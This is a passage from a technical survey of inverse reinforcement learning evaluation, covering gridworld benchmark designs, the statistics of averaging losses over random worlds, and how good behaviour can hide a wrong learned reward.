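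The *binary world* is harder still for methods that rely on similarity. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, describe it as a grid in which every cell is randomly red or blue. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colours of those nine cells. Changing one cell from red to blue can turn +1 into −1, while two blocks that differ in eight cells can have the same reward. An ordinary Gaussian process roughly assumes that blocks with similar colours have similar rewards. Jin and colleagues' method transforms the features before applying a Gaussian process, so it can learn to group blocks by their reward. It recovered the true rewards more accurately than the other four methods they compared. The binary world suits methods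 that learn their own features, much as objectworld suits Gaussian processes.

### Different worlds under the same name

Jin and colleagues also test their method on what they call the object world benchmark, but with a different reward rule. A cell's reward is +1 if it is within 1 step of a red object and 3 steps of a blue one, and −1 if it is within 3 steps of a blue object but not within 1 step of a red one. Red is the second colour here, and its radius is 1 instead of 2, so each red object covers 5 cells instead of 13.

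The following table shows how much this matters and gives the numbers of objects and colours. The percentages were calculated for this report from the rules for a 32 × 32 grid, not taken from the papers.

| Rule | Objects | Colours | Cells paying +1 | Cells paying −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 50 | 2 | 13% | 35% |
| Jin and colleagues | 50 | 2 | 5% | 43% |
| Levine and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 0.4% | 10% |
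| Levine and colleagues | 50 | 12 | 0.5% | 10% |

Changing the rule removes more than half of the cells worth visiting. One can't compare expected value differences between the two worlds, even though the name, the grid and the measure are the same.

Rusu and colleagues keep the original rule but vary the number of objects from 8 to 50. Their hyperbolic versions start to outperform the others as the number grows. The researchers suggest that hyperbolic space has more room to keep the areas around different objects apart. That may be right, but judging from the table, the scarcity of reward in worlds with few objects may also contribute. With eight objects, only about four cells in the grid give a reward of +1, and some worlds will have none. This leaves less room for a good method to show its advantage.

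Adding colours, which is meant to test whether a method can ignore distractors, has a similar side effect. If the number of objects stays at 50, going from 2 to 12 colours also removes nearly all of the positive cells. Testing only the effect of distractors would require adding objects too, so that the number with outer colours 1 and 2 stays the same.

### Recent gridworlds

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives enough detail to rebuild its three designs:

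| | Obstacles | Two starts | Uniform starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 6 × 6 | 10 × 10 | 8 × 8 |
| Unknown rewards | 3 | 100 | 64 |
| Distribution of each | Uniform from −100 to 0 | Gaussian, mean 0 | Gaussian, mean 0 |
| Demonstrator's β | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All three have the same five actions as objectworld, a 10% chance of a random action and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that tries to leave the grid stays where it is. The paper gives the Gaussian as N(0, 3) and reports that most rewards fall between −10 and 10, so 3 is presumably the standard deviation.

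In the two Gaussian designs, each cell has a 10% chance of being terminal, meaning the episode ends there. The 10% of cells with the highest rewards are also terminal. The paper calls these goals, but notes that the optimal policy may avoid them and stay in another cell with a positive reward forever. This should probably happen often, because a terminal cell gives its reward only once, and the highest reward among 100 cells is typically about 7.5. Staying in an ordinary cell with a reward of 1 per step is worth about 10 in total, ignoring random actions.

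Because every cell has its own independent reward, no method can generalise from one cell to another, so features don't help, and neither does the ability to learn complicated functions of them. A good account of uncertainty does help, and Bayesian methods have an advantage here because the true rewards come from exactly the prior they use. A new grid with fresh rewards would have nothing in common with the old one, so a transfer test has to keep the rewards and change something else, such as the transition probabilities.

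In the obstacle design, the learning method starts with the rewards for the goal (100) and for ordinary cells (−1). It only has to learn three penalties, one each for mud, water and lava. This takes little data because one demonstration can be informative about every lava cell at once. Both of the paper's methods for choosing where to request demonstrations found an optimal policy within 10 requests in every world.

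An earlier method learned nothing useful there because it requested every demonstration in the bottom-left corner, a jail that the agent can never leave. The method requests demonstrations where its predictions of the demonstrator's actions are least certain, and in jail all actions are equally good, so the demonstrator picks one at random. The paper includes the jail as a counterexample to this method, so this failure alone is little evidence of how the method does in ordinary worlds. But the method also stopped improving much after about 50 requests in the 8 × 8 grid, which has no jail, because it kept requesting demonstrations in cells where several actions were about equally good.

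The distribution of starting states matters too. In the 10 × 10 grid, with only two starting cells, one version of the paper's method weights each cell by how often the apprentice expects to visit it. This version reached zero regret by the 50th request, well ahead of its rivals, while the version without weights did no better than the rivals. In the 8 × 8 grid, where the agent can start anywhere, a method designed to learn the reward and one designed to reduce regret did about equally well on both objectives. An experimenter who tested only with uniform starts might conclude that the choice of objective doesn't matter.

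*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes to the other extreme from 100 unknown rewards and uses a small grid where the reward is known almost exactly in every cell but one. The prior for that cell has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. An apprentice starting in the corner can cut through the unknown cell to reach the goal sooner, or go round it. An apprentice that maximises the mean return cuts through, because the mean is 8.0 for that route and 5.2 for the way round. One that subtracts two standard deviations values the short cut at only 2.7 and goes round. With so few unknowns, the test can hardly separate good methods from mediocre ones, but a reader can see what the method is doing and why.

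Kim and colleagues instead make the demonstrators the source of difficulty. Their 20 × 20 grid has no random movement, and the episode ends when the agent reaches one particular corner. The grid has 20 portals, each with a different entrance. At an entrance, a fifth action, IN, moves the agent to another cell. Anywhere else, IN does nothing. A demonstrator acts optimally at the portals it knows and otherwise behaves as if there were none. Each demonstrator provides 100 trajectories of 40 steps from random starting cells, and Kim and colleagues repeat the test on 20 random maps.

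Kim and colleagues also tried a case in which the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on. With all 20 demonstrators, the last one is optimal. In this case, the suboptimality of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for their method, and from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved when every demonstrator knew only one portal, so it does much better on the portal grid when some of the demonstrators are good.

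Grids can also be easy for linear methods. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) divides a 16 × 16 grid into 64 blocks of 2 × 2 cells and gives every cell in a block the same reward. (The paper is dated 2026, but it cites nothing later than 2013, and the design is a variation on a grid from 2004.) Actions are random 30% of the time. Three random blocks have positive rewards and the rest have negative ones. The features indicate which block the agent is in, so the true reward is linear in them and a more flexible method has no advantage. There are as many unknown rewards as in the 8 × 8 grid above, but each applies to four cells, so a demonstrator crossing a block usually makes more than one choice that gives evidence about its reward.

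### Random movement, discounting and noise

Random movement can make the reward easier to learn. Suppose the direct route to a goal runs alongside four cells of lava, and going round adds two steps at −1 each. If actions always succeed, an optimal demonstrator walks past the lava whatever the penalty, so its behaviour gives no information about the penalty's size. If 10% of actions are random, with all five equally likely, each step beside the lava has a 2% chance of ending in it. Over four steps, the expected loss is about 0.08 times the penalty, so the demonstrator goes round if the penalty is more than about 25. With 30% random actions, as in objectworld, it goes round if the penalty is more than about 8. These figures ignore discounting and what happens after a fall. Random movement also knocks the demonstrator off its usual path, which shows how it behaves in more of the world. Methods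 that use the transition probabilities can use this information to infer the reward, while a method that only copies actions learns to go round without learning why.

The discount factor determines how much distant rewards matter. Crossing Kim and colleagues' grid from corner to corner takes 38 steps, and at their discount factor of 0.95, a reward that far away keeps 14% of its value. At 0.9 it would keep only 2%, and a method could get distant rewards badly wrong with almost no effect on its score. The discount factor also changes the scale of the scores. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, so the same mistake, repeated at every step, loses twice as much value.

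The demonstrator's noise depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. If one action is better than another by 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β = 1, 7.4 times as likely when β = 2, and 55 times as likely when β = 4. In the obstacle grid, where rewards run to 100, actions often differ by 10 or more, and a demonstrator with β = 4 would then almost never choose the worse one. The same β gives a noisier demonstrator in the 10 × 10 grid, where the rewards are smaller. To compare noise across worlds, one should report how often the demonstrator chooses a suboptimal action, or how much value it loses.

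More noise puts methods that assume an optimal demonstrator at a disadvantage. In objectworld, Levine and colleagues also tested their earlier method FIRL, which can combine features in nonlinear ways but treats every demonstrated action as optimal. It did worse than the Gaussian process, probably because the demonstrations were noisy. In one example, it learned an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes would have been optimal. Maximum entropy IRL, the other main alternative to the Gaussian process, seems to have failed for a different reason, since it could handle the noise but not the reward rule.

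## How should results be averaged over random worlds?

Researchers usually run a method in many random worlds and report the mean loss. This mean estimates the loss to expect if the same program generated another world, drew a true reward, simulated demonstrations and ran the method once. It therefore depends on the program as well as the method.

### Where the variation comes from

Losses differ between runs for four reasons. The worlds differ in their layouts and transition probabilities, and in their true rewards. A noisy demonstrator behaves differently each time, even in the same world with the same reward. Many methods also make random choices. For example, Levine and colleagues' method restarts its search from random points because it can otherwise get stuck on a poor solution.

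Suppose an experimenter generates W worlds, each with its own true reward, records D sets of demonstrations in each world, and runs the method K times on each set. Let σ_w be the standard deviation due to the worlds and their rewards, σ_d the part due to the demonstrations, and σ_a the part due to the algorithm. The variance of the overall mean is then

σ_w²/W + σ_d²/(WD) + σ_a²/(WDK).

Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean and the quantity it estimates. Say the three standard deviations are 3, 2 and 1, and there is time for 20 runs. The last column below shows roughly what an experimenter would get by treating the 20 runs as independent:

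| Design | Actual standard error | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 worlds, one run in each | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 worlds, four sets of demonstrations in each | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| 1 world, 20 sets of demonstrations | 3.04 | 0.50 |

For a fixed number of runs, it's best to use a new world each time, although a few repeats in the same world help show where the variation comes from. Doing every run in one world is the least reliable design, but its results look the most precise because they leave out the variation between worlds.

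The same issue arises in transfer tests. Levine and colleagues score each learned reward in four extra worlds and repeat the test eight times. That gives 32 transfer scores for each method but only eight learned rewards, so the scores are not 32 independent observations. It is safer to average each reward's four scores and treat the eight averages as the observations.

Papers often report how many random seeds they used, but a seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator) can control different things. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each of the 16 seeds gives a new combination of rewards, terminal states and starting states, as far as the design allows these to vary. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), each seed is a new run in the same four environments. Error bars over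 the first kind of seed indicate what to expect in a new world, while error bars over the second kind cover only new runs in those four environments.

### Five worlds and two methods

Suppose methods A and B each run once in the same five worlds. The range is the gap between the best and worst achievable true value.

| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
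| Loss of B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Range | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 |

Which method is better depends on the summary:

| Summary | A | B | Better | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 4 | 3 | B | Expected loss in a new world |
| Median loss | 1 | 3 | A | Loss in a typical world |
| Mean normalised regret | 0.10 | 0.24 | A | Expected share of a new world's range that is lost |
| Total loss / total range | 0.10 | 0.075 | B | Share lost of all the value at stake |

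Someone who will use the method in many worlds and cares about the total loss should look at the mean. The median is more relevant to someone who wants to know what will probably happen in one new world. But it ignores the size of A's large loss, and would still be 1 if A had lost 150 in the fifth world.

The mean normalised regret gives every world equal weight, so B does badly because it loses 30% of the range in four worlds out of five. Dividing total loss by total range weights each world's normalised regret by that world's range. The fifth world, where B loses only 2% of the range, then gets 80% of the weight.

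The mean loss and the ratio of totals make sense only if a unit of reward means the same thing in every world. Dividing every reward in the fifth world by 16 changes no optimal policy, but it reduces A's loss there to 1, B's to about 0.19 and the range to 10. A then has the lower mean loss, 1 against 2.4, and the lower ratio of totals, 0.10 against 0.24. The mean normalised regrets stay the same. So if the program sets the scale of each world's rewards arbitrarily, one should normalise before averaging. If every world has the same penalty per step and some worlds are bigger, the raw losses are comparable, and there is more reward to lose in the bigger ones.

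The result also depends on the mix of worlds. If a fraction p of the worlds are like the fifth one, A's expected loss is 1 + 15p and B's is 3, so A is better on average when p is below about 13%. A researcher could reverse the result by changing one setting in the program.

### Two normalisations from 2026

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use a ratio of totals. They simulate a person who weighs five priorities when choosing which of five candidates should receive something, and a learner that infers the weights from the person's pairwise choices. To score the learned weights, they divide the average regret over 300 random decisions by the average range over the same decisions. They repeat this for 40 random sets of true weights and report the mean, with bars of one standard error.

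This seems a good combination. One person's decisions all share the same unit of value, so decisions where little is at stake should count for less. There is no obvious common unit between people, and here each simulated person counts equally.

Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, normalise each environment separately. They divide a policy's total cost by the optimal cost instead of by the range, so a perfect policy scores 1. They study ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best achievable result is often unknown, so they choose an optimal policy and its value function first, then construct an environment in which that policy is provably optimal.

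Dividing a method's loss by the optimal value works for quantities with a natural zero, such as fuel used, but it is risky for the rewards in IRL tests. Suppose the best policy in a world is worth 10, the worst is worth 0, and a method loses 1, or 10% of the optimum. If episodes never end and the discount factor is 0.9, adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 10 to the value of every policy. The method still loses 1, but that is now 5% of the optimum, even though the differences between policies have not changed. Dividing the loss by the range between the best and worst values gives 10% in both cases. Dividing by the optimum also gives enormous scores when the optimal value is close to zero.

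### Error bars

In the five-world example, A's losses have a standard deviation of 6.7, so the standard error of their mean is 6.7/√5 = 3.0. This is large compared with the difference of 1 between the two methods' means. If a fifth of all worlds are like the fifth one, a sample of five new worlds would contain no such world about a third of the time, and A would then have the lower mean. Even with 50 worlds, A would have the lower mean about 10% of the time, although B is better on average.

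The standard deviation describes how much the losses vary between worlds, and the standard error describes how precisely the experiment has measured the mean. As the number of worlds grows, the standard deviation settles at a fixed value while the standard error shrinks towards zero. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for reinforcement learning in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the mean may not resemble the performance of any individual run.

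IRL papers vary in how many worlds they use and in which of these they report:

| Experiment | Worlds | Error bars | Chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 8 | Standard error | 66% |
| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis | 100 | Standard error and 80% percentile band | 0.6% |
| *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 16 | Standard error | 44% |
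| Kim and colleagues | 20 | Standard deviation | 36% |

Readers can easily misinterpret these bars. With 20 worlds, a standard deviation is 4.5 times as large as the corresponding standard error, so someone who mistook Kim and colleagues' standard deviations for standard errors would think their means were far less certain than they are. Readers can also overestimate certainty by treating one standard error as the limit of what is plausible. With 16 worlds and roughly normal losses, the mean plus or minus one standard error contains the true mean only about two thirds of the time, and a 95% interval needs bars about twice as long. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's choice is the most informative, because it shows both the variation between worlds and the precision of the mean.

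Symmetric error bars are also a poor fit for losses, which can't be negative. The standard 95% interval for A's mean is 4 ± 8.3, or −4.3 to 12.3. The conference checklist reproduced in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against bars that extend to impossible values.

A bootstrap interval avoids this. The method draws five worlds at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and computes their mean loss. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the ends of the interval. For A, the interval runs from 1 to 10. But resampling can't account for kinds of worlds that the original sample missed.

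Many IRL papers also compare several methods across many settings. In 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Comparing methods in the same worlds

If two methods run in the same worlds, analysing the difference between their losses in each world is usually better than comparing their separate means. Suppose method C loses 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 and 16.6 in the five worlds. Its mean loss is 4.5, with a standard error of 3.0. Treating the samples as independent gives a difference from A of 0.5, with a standard error of 4.3. But C loses between 0.4 and 0.6 more than A in every world, and the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.045. Both methods do badly in the fifth world, and subtracting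 their losses removes that shared variation.

Pairing doesn't make the comparison between A and B more precise. B's loss is the same in every world, so the differences vary as much as A's losses do, and the mean difference still has a standard error of 3.0.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis go further and give every method the same demonstration in each world, so that no method benefits from a more informative one. Methods that choose their own demonstrations can't share them. Flanigan and Si let each version of their learner choose its own questions, because a fixed list might suit one version better. They still score all versions on the same 300 decisions.

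Two programs given the same seed can still face different worlds. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the variants share 50 seeds. The three simpler variants use each seed in the same way to generate the environment's randomness, but the two that use neural networks first split off a separate random stream to initialise the networks. It's safer to generate the worlds and demonstrations first, save them, and load the same files for every method.

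When two conditions are compared over random worlds, the world should be the unit of analysis, because the aim is almost always to draw conclusions about new worlds. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) treats tasks this way. It tests whether true rewards work better than random ones as feedback for a learner, using 40 tasks and three seeds on each benchmark. For each task, it averages over the seeds and then takes the difference between the two conditions, which gives 40 paired differences. Averaging over the tasks first would give only three differences, one per seed, and would hide how much the effect varies between tasks. That might be acceptable if only these 40 tasks were of interest.

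Ouerdane and colleagues did not use pairing when they trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm with two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights. They used 160 random control problems, 80 for each optimiser. The variance of the normalised cost was 2.59 times as large for one optimiser as for the other, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They conclude that the choice of optimiser affects how consistent the results are. They may well be right, but their test assumes normally distributed scores, and a few very bad runs with one optimiser could produce a large variance ratio. Training both optimisers on the same 80 problems would have taken the same number of runs and ruled out the possibility that one got harder problems.

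### Rare failures and worst cases

A small sample can easily miss a rare failure, as the last column of the table above shows. If a method fails in 5% of worlds, the chance of seeing no failures in n worlds is 0.95ⁿ. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simple navigation task, about 5% of the runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time, and would then overstate the average performance and understate the variation. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, but a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure requires 59 runs.

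A method that succeeds in every world in a small sample may still fail in others. Both of the main methods in the PAC paper succeeded in all 16 obstacle worlds, so the standard error of their final loss and the width of a bootstrap interval are zero. An interval for the success rate is a better summary. The Wilson interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses for a similar purpose, is 81% to 100% for 16 successes out of 16, so the results are compatible with failure in almost a fifth of such worlds.

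The largest loss in the sample is a natural measure of the worst case, but it tends to grow with the number of worlds, so comparing the worst of 100 worlds with the worst of 8 is unfair. The 90th percentile avoids this problem but takes a fairly large sample to estimate. Another option is the mean loss in the worst tenth of worlds, which also reflects how bad the failures are.

Flanigan and Si use linear programming instead of sampling to find the worst case, the decision where the learned weights lose the most. Using the worst case instead of the average reverses the ranking of two kinds of simulated people. The learner's average regret is 0.5% of the range when people toss a coin to settle hard choices, and 1.1% when they go by their most important decisive priority. In the worst case, the figures are 21% and 17% respectively. The researchers attribute this to the second group's answers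 exaggerating priorities that really are important, so that even the learner's worst mistakes favour candidates with some merit.

Their worst-case score divides the largest regret by the largest range, and these may come from different decisions. In the five-world example, this calculation gives B a score of 3/160, or about 2%, although B loses 30% of the range in four of the worlds. The largest normalised regret is 30% for B and 10% for A.

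The PAC paper includes another kind of tail summary, in which the target is for the apprentice's regret to be below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the grid with two starting cells, the paper's best method achieved this for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 requests. This probability comes from the method's beliefs about the reward in a single world, so it doesn't mean that the apprentice does well in 90% of worlds. It can also be misleading if the prior or the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

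### Interquartile means

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much published comparisons depend on chance. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of runs. Most papers on this benchmark used three to five runs per game and reported the median score across games. With so few runs, the median varied enough that two algorithms could swap ranks. A reliable estimate took 50 to 100 runs.

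They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary mean, and it varied less between samples than the median. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few very high scores can make an agent look better than it typically is.

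Policy loss is different, because its extreme values are usually failures. With five worlds, the interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest losses, so it ignores the world where A loses 16 and gives 1 for A and 3 for B. Patterson and colleagues object for the same reason. DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried, and discarding those runs hides a weakness of the algorithm. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks where some are trivial and others nearly impossible. Random worlds can be like that, but someone who reports an interquartile mean of policy loss should also report the ordinary mean and a tail summary.

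Two of the IRL experiments in the table are more recent than Agarwal and colleagues' paper, and both report ordinary means. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does use the interquartile mean. It deals with the related problem of correcting a faulty reward function, and it scores policies by their true reward. It went from three seeds to nine to check that its results weren't due to chance. With nine runs, the interquartile mean discards the best two and the worst two. This is a questionable choice for a paper about reward hacking, where an agent exploits errors in its reward function, because how badly the two worst runs went doesn't affect the result.

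The bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend also needs changing for random worlds. They resample the runs within each game and always keep the same games, which makes sense for a fixed benchmark. If each world has only one run, every resample is identical to the original data, and the interval has zero width. The bootstrap should resample the worlds instead, keeping all the methods' results for each world together.

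They also suggest plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold. For losses, the equivalent is the share of worlds where the loss exceeds each threshold. In the example, the share above 2 is 20% for A and 100% for B, and the share above 10 is 20% for A and 0% for B. The curves cross, which is why the mean and the median disagree. If one method's curve were never above the other's, that method would do at least as well on both the mean and the median.

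### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per world, giving each method's loss and the best and worst achievable values. Another group can then calculate any of the summaries above. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs so that others could reanalyse them. A paper should also state:

- **How the program generates worlds**, including the distribution of true rewards and any worlds it rejects. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, for example, put a wall in each cell of a maze with probability 1/4, then reject any maze where more than a quarter of the cells are walls. Their average is therefore for mazes that are more open than the first rule would suggest.
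- **What changes between runs**, and which worlds, demonstrations and random numbers the methods share.
- **How it calculates the loss**: the discount factor, the weights on the starting states, and whether it normalises before or after averaging.
- **The number of independent worlds**, and whether the error bars show standard deviations, standard errors or intervals.
- **The difference between the main methods**, with its own interval, and at least one summary of the worst results.
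- **Which run it scores**, if a method runs several times in a world. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm, CURL, had appeared to beat an older one, DER, because its score was the maximum over several evaluations during training. When they scored both in the same way, DER was better. An IRL method may keep the best of several restarts, but it has to choose without using the true reward.

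## When does a low policy loss hide a wrong reward?

More worlds and better statistics make the estimate of policy loss more precise, but a wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour, as in the example of the locked room. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe this as one of two errors of the rollout method, which judges a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy. The method can pass a wrong reward that happens to give good behaviour in the test world, or fail a correct reward because the training algorithm didn't find a good policy for it.

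### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

In the L/R/U example, the true rewards of the three absorbing states are 1, 0.8 and 0. Suppose a method returns 1, 0 and 0.8, which swaps R and U. The agent still goes to L, so the policy loss is zero. The reward that swapped L and R had a loss of 1.8. The comparison changes if one of the three states becomes unreachable:

| World | Loss with R and U swapped | Loss with L and R swapped |
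|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.8 |
| L unreachable | 7.2 | 0 |
| R unreachable | 0 | 0 |
| U unreachable | 0 | 1.8 |

Without L, an agent that optimizes the first reward goes to U and loses all of the 7.2 it could have earned by going to R. The second reward, which scored worse before, now has a policy loss of zero.

Gleave and colleagues use an example with the same structure to point out that only a small subset of the rewards that give the desired behaviour in one environment match what the user wants. Here, a demonstrator who always goes to L provides no evidence about whether R is better than U, so the method had to rank them without any. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would provide some, because it goes to R about 14% of the time and to U about once in 9,400 attempts.

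### Bad behaviour from a correct reward

The second error can occur only in tasks too large for exact planning. Suppose a method returns the true reward for L/R/U, but the training algorithm gets stuck on a policy that goes to R. The loss is 1.8, the same as if the method had swapped L and R.

Scoring the demonstrator under the learned reward as well can often distinguish the two cases. If the demonstrator earns more learned reward than the trained policy, the training has failed, even if something else is also wrong. If the trained policy earns more learned reward than the demonstrator but less true reward, the learned reward ranks the two policies incorrectly. In the first case above, the demonstrator earns 9 and the policy 7.2. With L and R swapped, it's the other way round.

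In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, and found a large training failure. A real captain's true reward is unknown, so one of their scores is how often a simulated ship reaches its destination. One of their methods trains a policy alongside the reward, and that policy succeeded only 4% of the time. When they froze the reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 9% for random moves. Judging the reward by the first policy alone would have meant dismissing a fairly useful reward.

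More training can also expose a bad reward. With a simpler reward, a weighted sum of features, the success rate of the new policy rose to 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as the policy learned to loiter in high-reward areas. If the researchers had stopped training at the peak, the final success rate would have been more than twice as high. The same reward produced the most realistic routes when the researchers used a planning algorithm instead of training a policy, so the ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers turned rewards into behaviour.

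In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied learned rewards that look good with the policy trained alongside them but can't train a new one, which is the opposite of the 4% failure. They learned the rewards from preferences between pairs of trajectories, and found that how severe the problem was depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories in the data. A likely reason for the problem is that the original policy visits only some states, and the reward can be badly wrong in the others without affecting it. A new policy starts elsewhere and may run into those errors.

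*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests its repaired rewards by training new policies with different random seeds, and the rewards generally worked. Training for longer improved the results in the pandemic task, but made them worse in the insulin task when it went far beyond the number of steps used while repairing the reward. The paper recommends using the same number of steps to repair the reward and to train the new policy. That may be sensible in practice, but the insulin reward is still wrong in ways that more thorough optimisation will expose.

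### Transfer tests

A transfer test looks for wrong rewards directly, by computing the optimal policy for the learned reward in a new world and scoring it there. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown videos of learned policies on a stretch of highway that differed from the training one. In their 2011 paper, Levine and colleagues made the comparison systematic. They compared each learned reward's EVD in its training world with its EVD in the four extra worlds. (Their poster gives ten new object placements for objectworld instead of four.)

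In objectworld, the new worlds had the same size and number of colours, but the objects were in different places. The number of demonstrations ranged from 4 to 128. The Gaussian process method's learned rewards also worked well in the new worlds, and distractor colours harmed it less than they harmed the older methods. But it had also beaten those methods in the training worlds, so the transfer test mostly confirmed what the ordinary test had found.

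The highway results were more revealing. The agent drives on a three-lane road where all other vehicles move at a constant speed. It can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. Each other vehicle is a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features give the agent's speed and lane, and its distance from the nearest vehicle of each kind, in front and behind. The task is to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. As in objectworld, the rule depends on a combination of features, so a linear reward can't express it.

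Levine and colleagues gave each method between 2 and 64 simulated demonstrations of 32 steps. With yes-or-no indicators of distance as features, the Gaussian process method did only modestly better than the others on the training highways, but much better on the new ones. With the distances themselves as features, the linear methods had difficulty even on the training highways.

Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned reasonable rewards in terms of the wrong features. Suppose, for example, that all the police vehicles on one highway are motorcycles. A reward that penalises speeding near motorcycles then gives perfect behaviour there, and the ordinary test gives it the same score as the true reward. On another highway, the agent slows down for civilian motorcycles and speeds past police cars.

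The researchers repeated the test with between 2 and 16 human demonstrations of the same task, in which the driver tried not to exceed speed 2 near police cars. The human driving was suboptimal, but the Gaussian process method again came closest to the intended policy. Its reward correctly penalised speeding near the police, a relationship the other methods did not capture accurately. It did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones, which the researchers take as a sign that their model of mistakes describes human mistakes reasonably well. A second task, with a speed limit in the right-hand lane instead of near the police, gave similar results.

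The human test has a true reward only because the experimenters chose the task. If the driver also disliked changing lanes, a method that correctly learned this would score worse. The scoring also differs slightly from policy loss. According to the poster, the human test compared learned policies with the noisy policy for the true reward rather than the best policy, so a learned policy that drove better than the noisy one could score below zero.

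### Which reward to carry to a new world

A transfer test can show that a reward fails in a new world, but not which reward to use instead. Most methods return one of the many rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average of the consistent rewards, or centroid. The optimal policy for the centroid has the lowest average loss over all these rewards, including in a new world, by the same argument as for Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean.

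The average depends on which rewards one includes, since the full set is infinitely large. Ramachandran and Amir suggested giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral choice favours some policies over others. The earlier two-room example illustrates the size of the bias. There are four deterministic policies, because the agent can stay or cross in each room. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, staying in both rooms is optimal only about 3% of the time, because one room is usually better than the other and it's worth crossing once to reach it.

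Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the optimal values and of the differences in value between actions. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for an equally large set of rewards, at least in the original world. These limits also give the centroid a simple formula. If the demonstrator is optimal, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. If the demonstrator gets a bonus for randomness, the centroid assigns each action the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it.

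In the original world, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward, provided the assumptions about the demonstrator are correct. In a new world, it can give a policy that does very badly under the true reward. For example, suppose a demonstrator in a corridor of five cells, with a wall at each end, starts in cell 1, walks right to cell 5 and stays there. In the new world, the action "right" moves the agent left. The centroid still gives a reward of 1 for choosing "right" in cell 1, where the agent now bumps into the wall. The agent can therefore collect the maximum centroid reward forever without leaving cell 1. If the demonstrator only cared about being in cell 5, this policy gets zero true reward.

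The average includes rewards for taking particular actions as well as for being in particular places. Someone who knows that only places matter should exclude the action rewards before averaging, but the simple formula would then no longer apply. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, on a 10 × 10 grid with all four moves reversed, show the same tendency to repeat the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli compare policies visually and don't report a loss under a hidden true reward, so the simulations don't establish how well the centroid transfers. They also acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered the logarithmic formula and found that it can fail in new environments.

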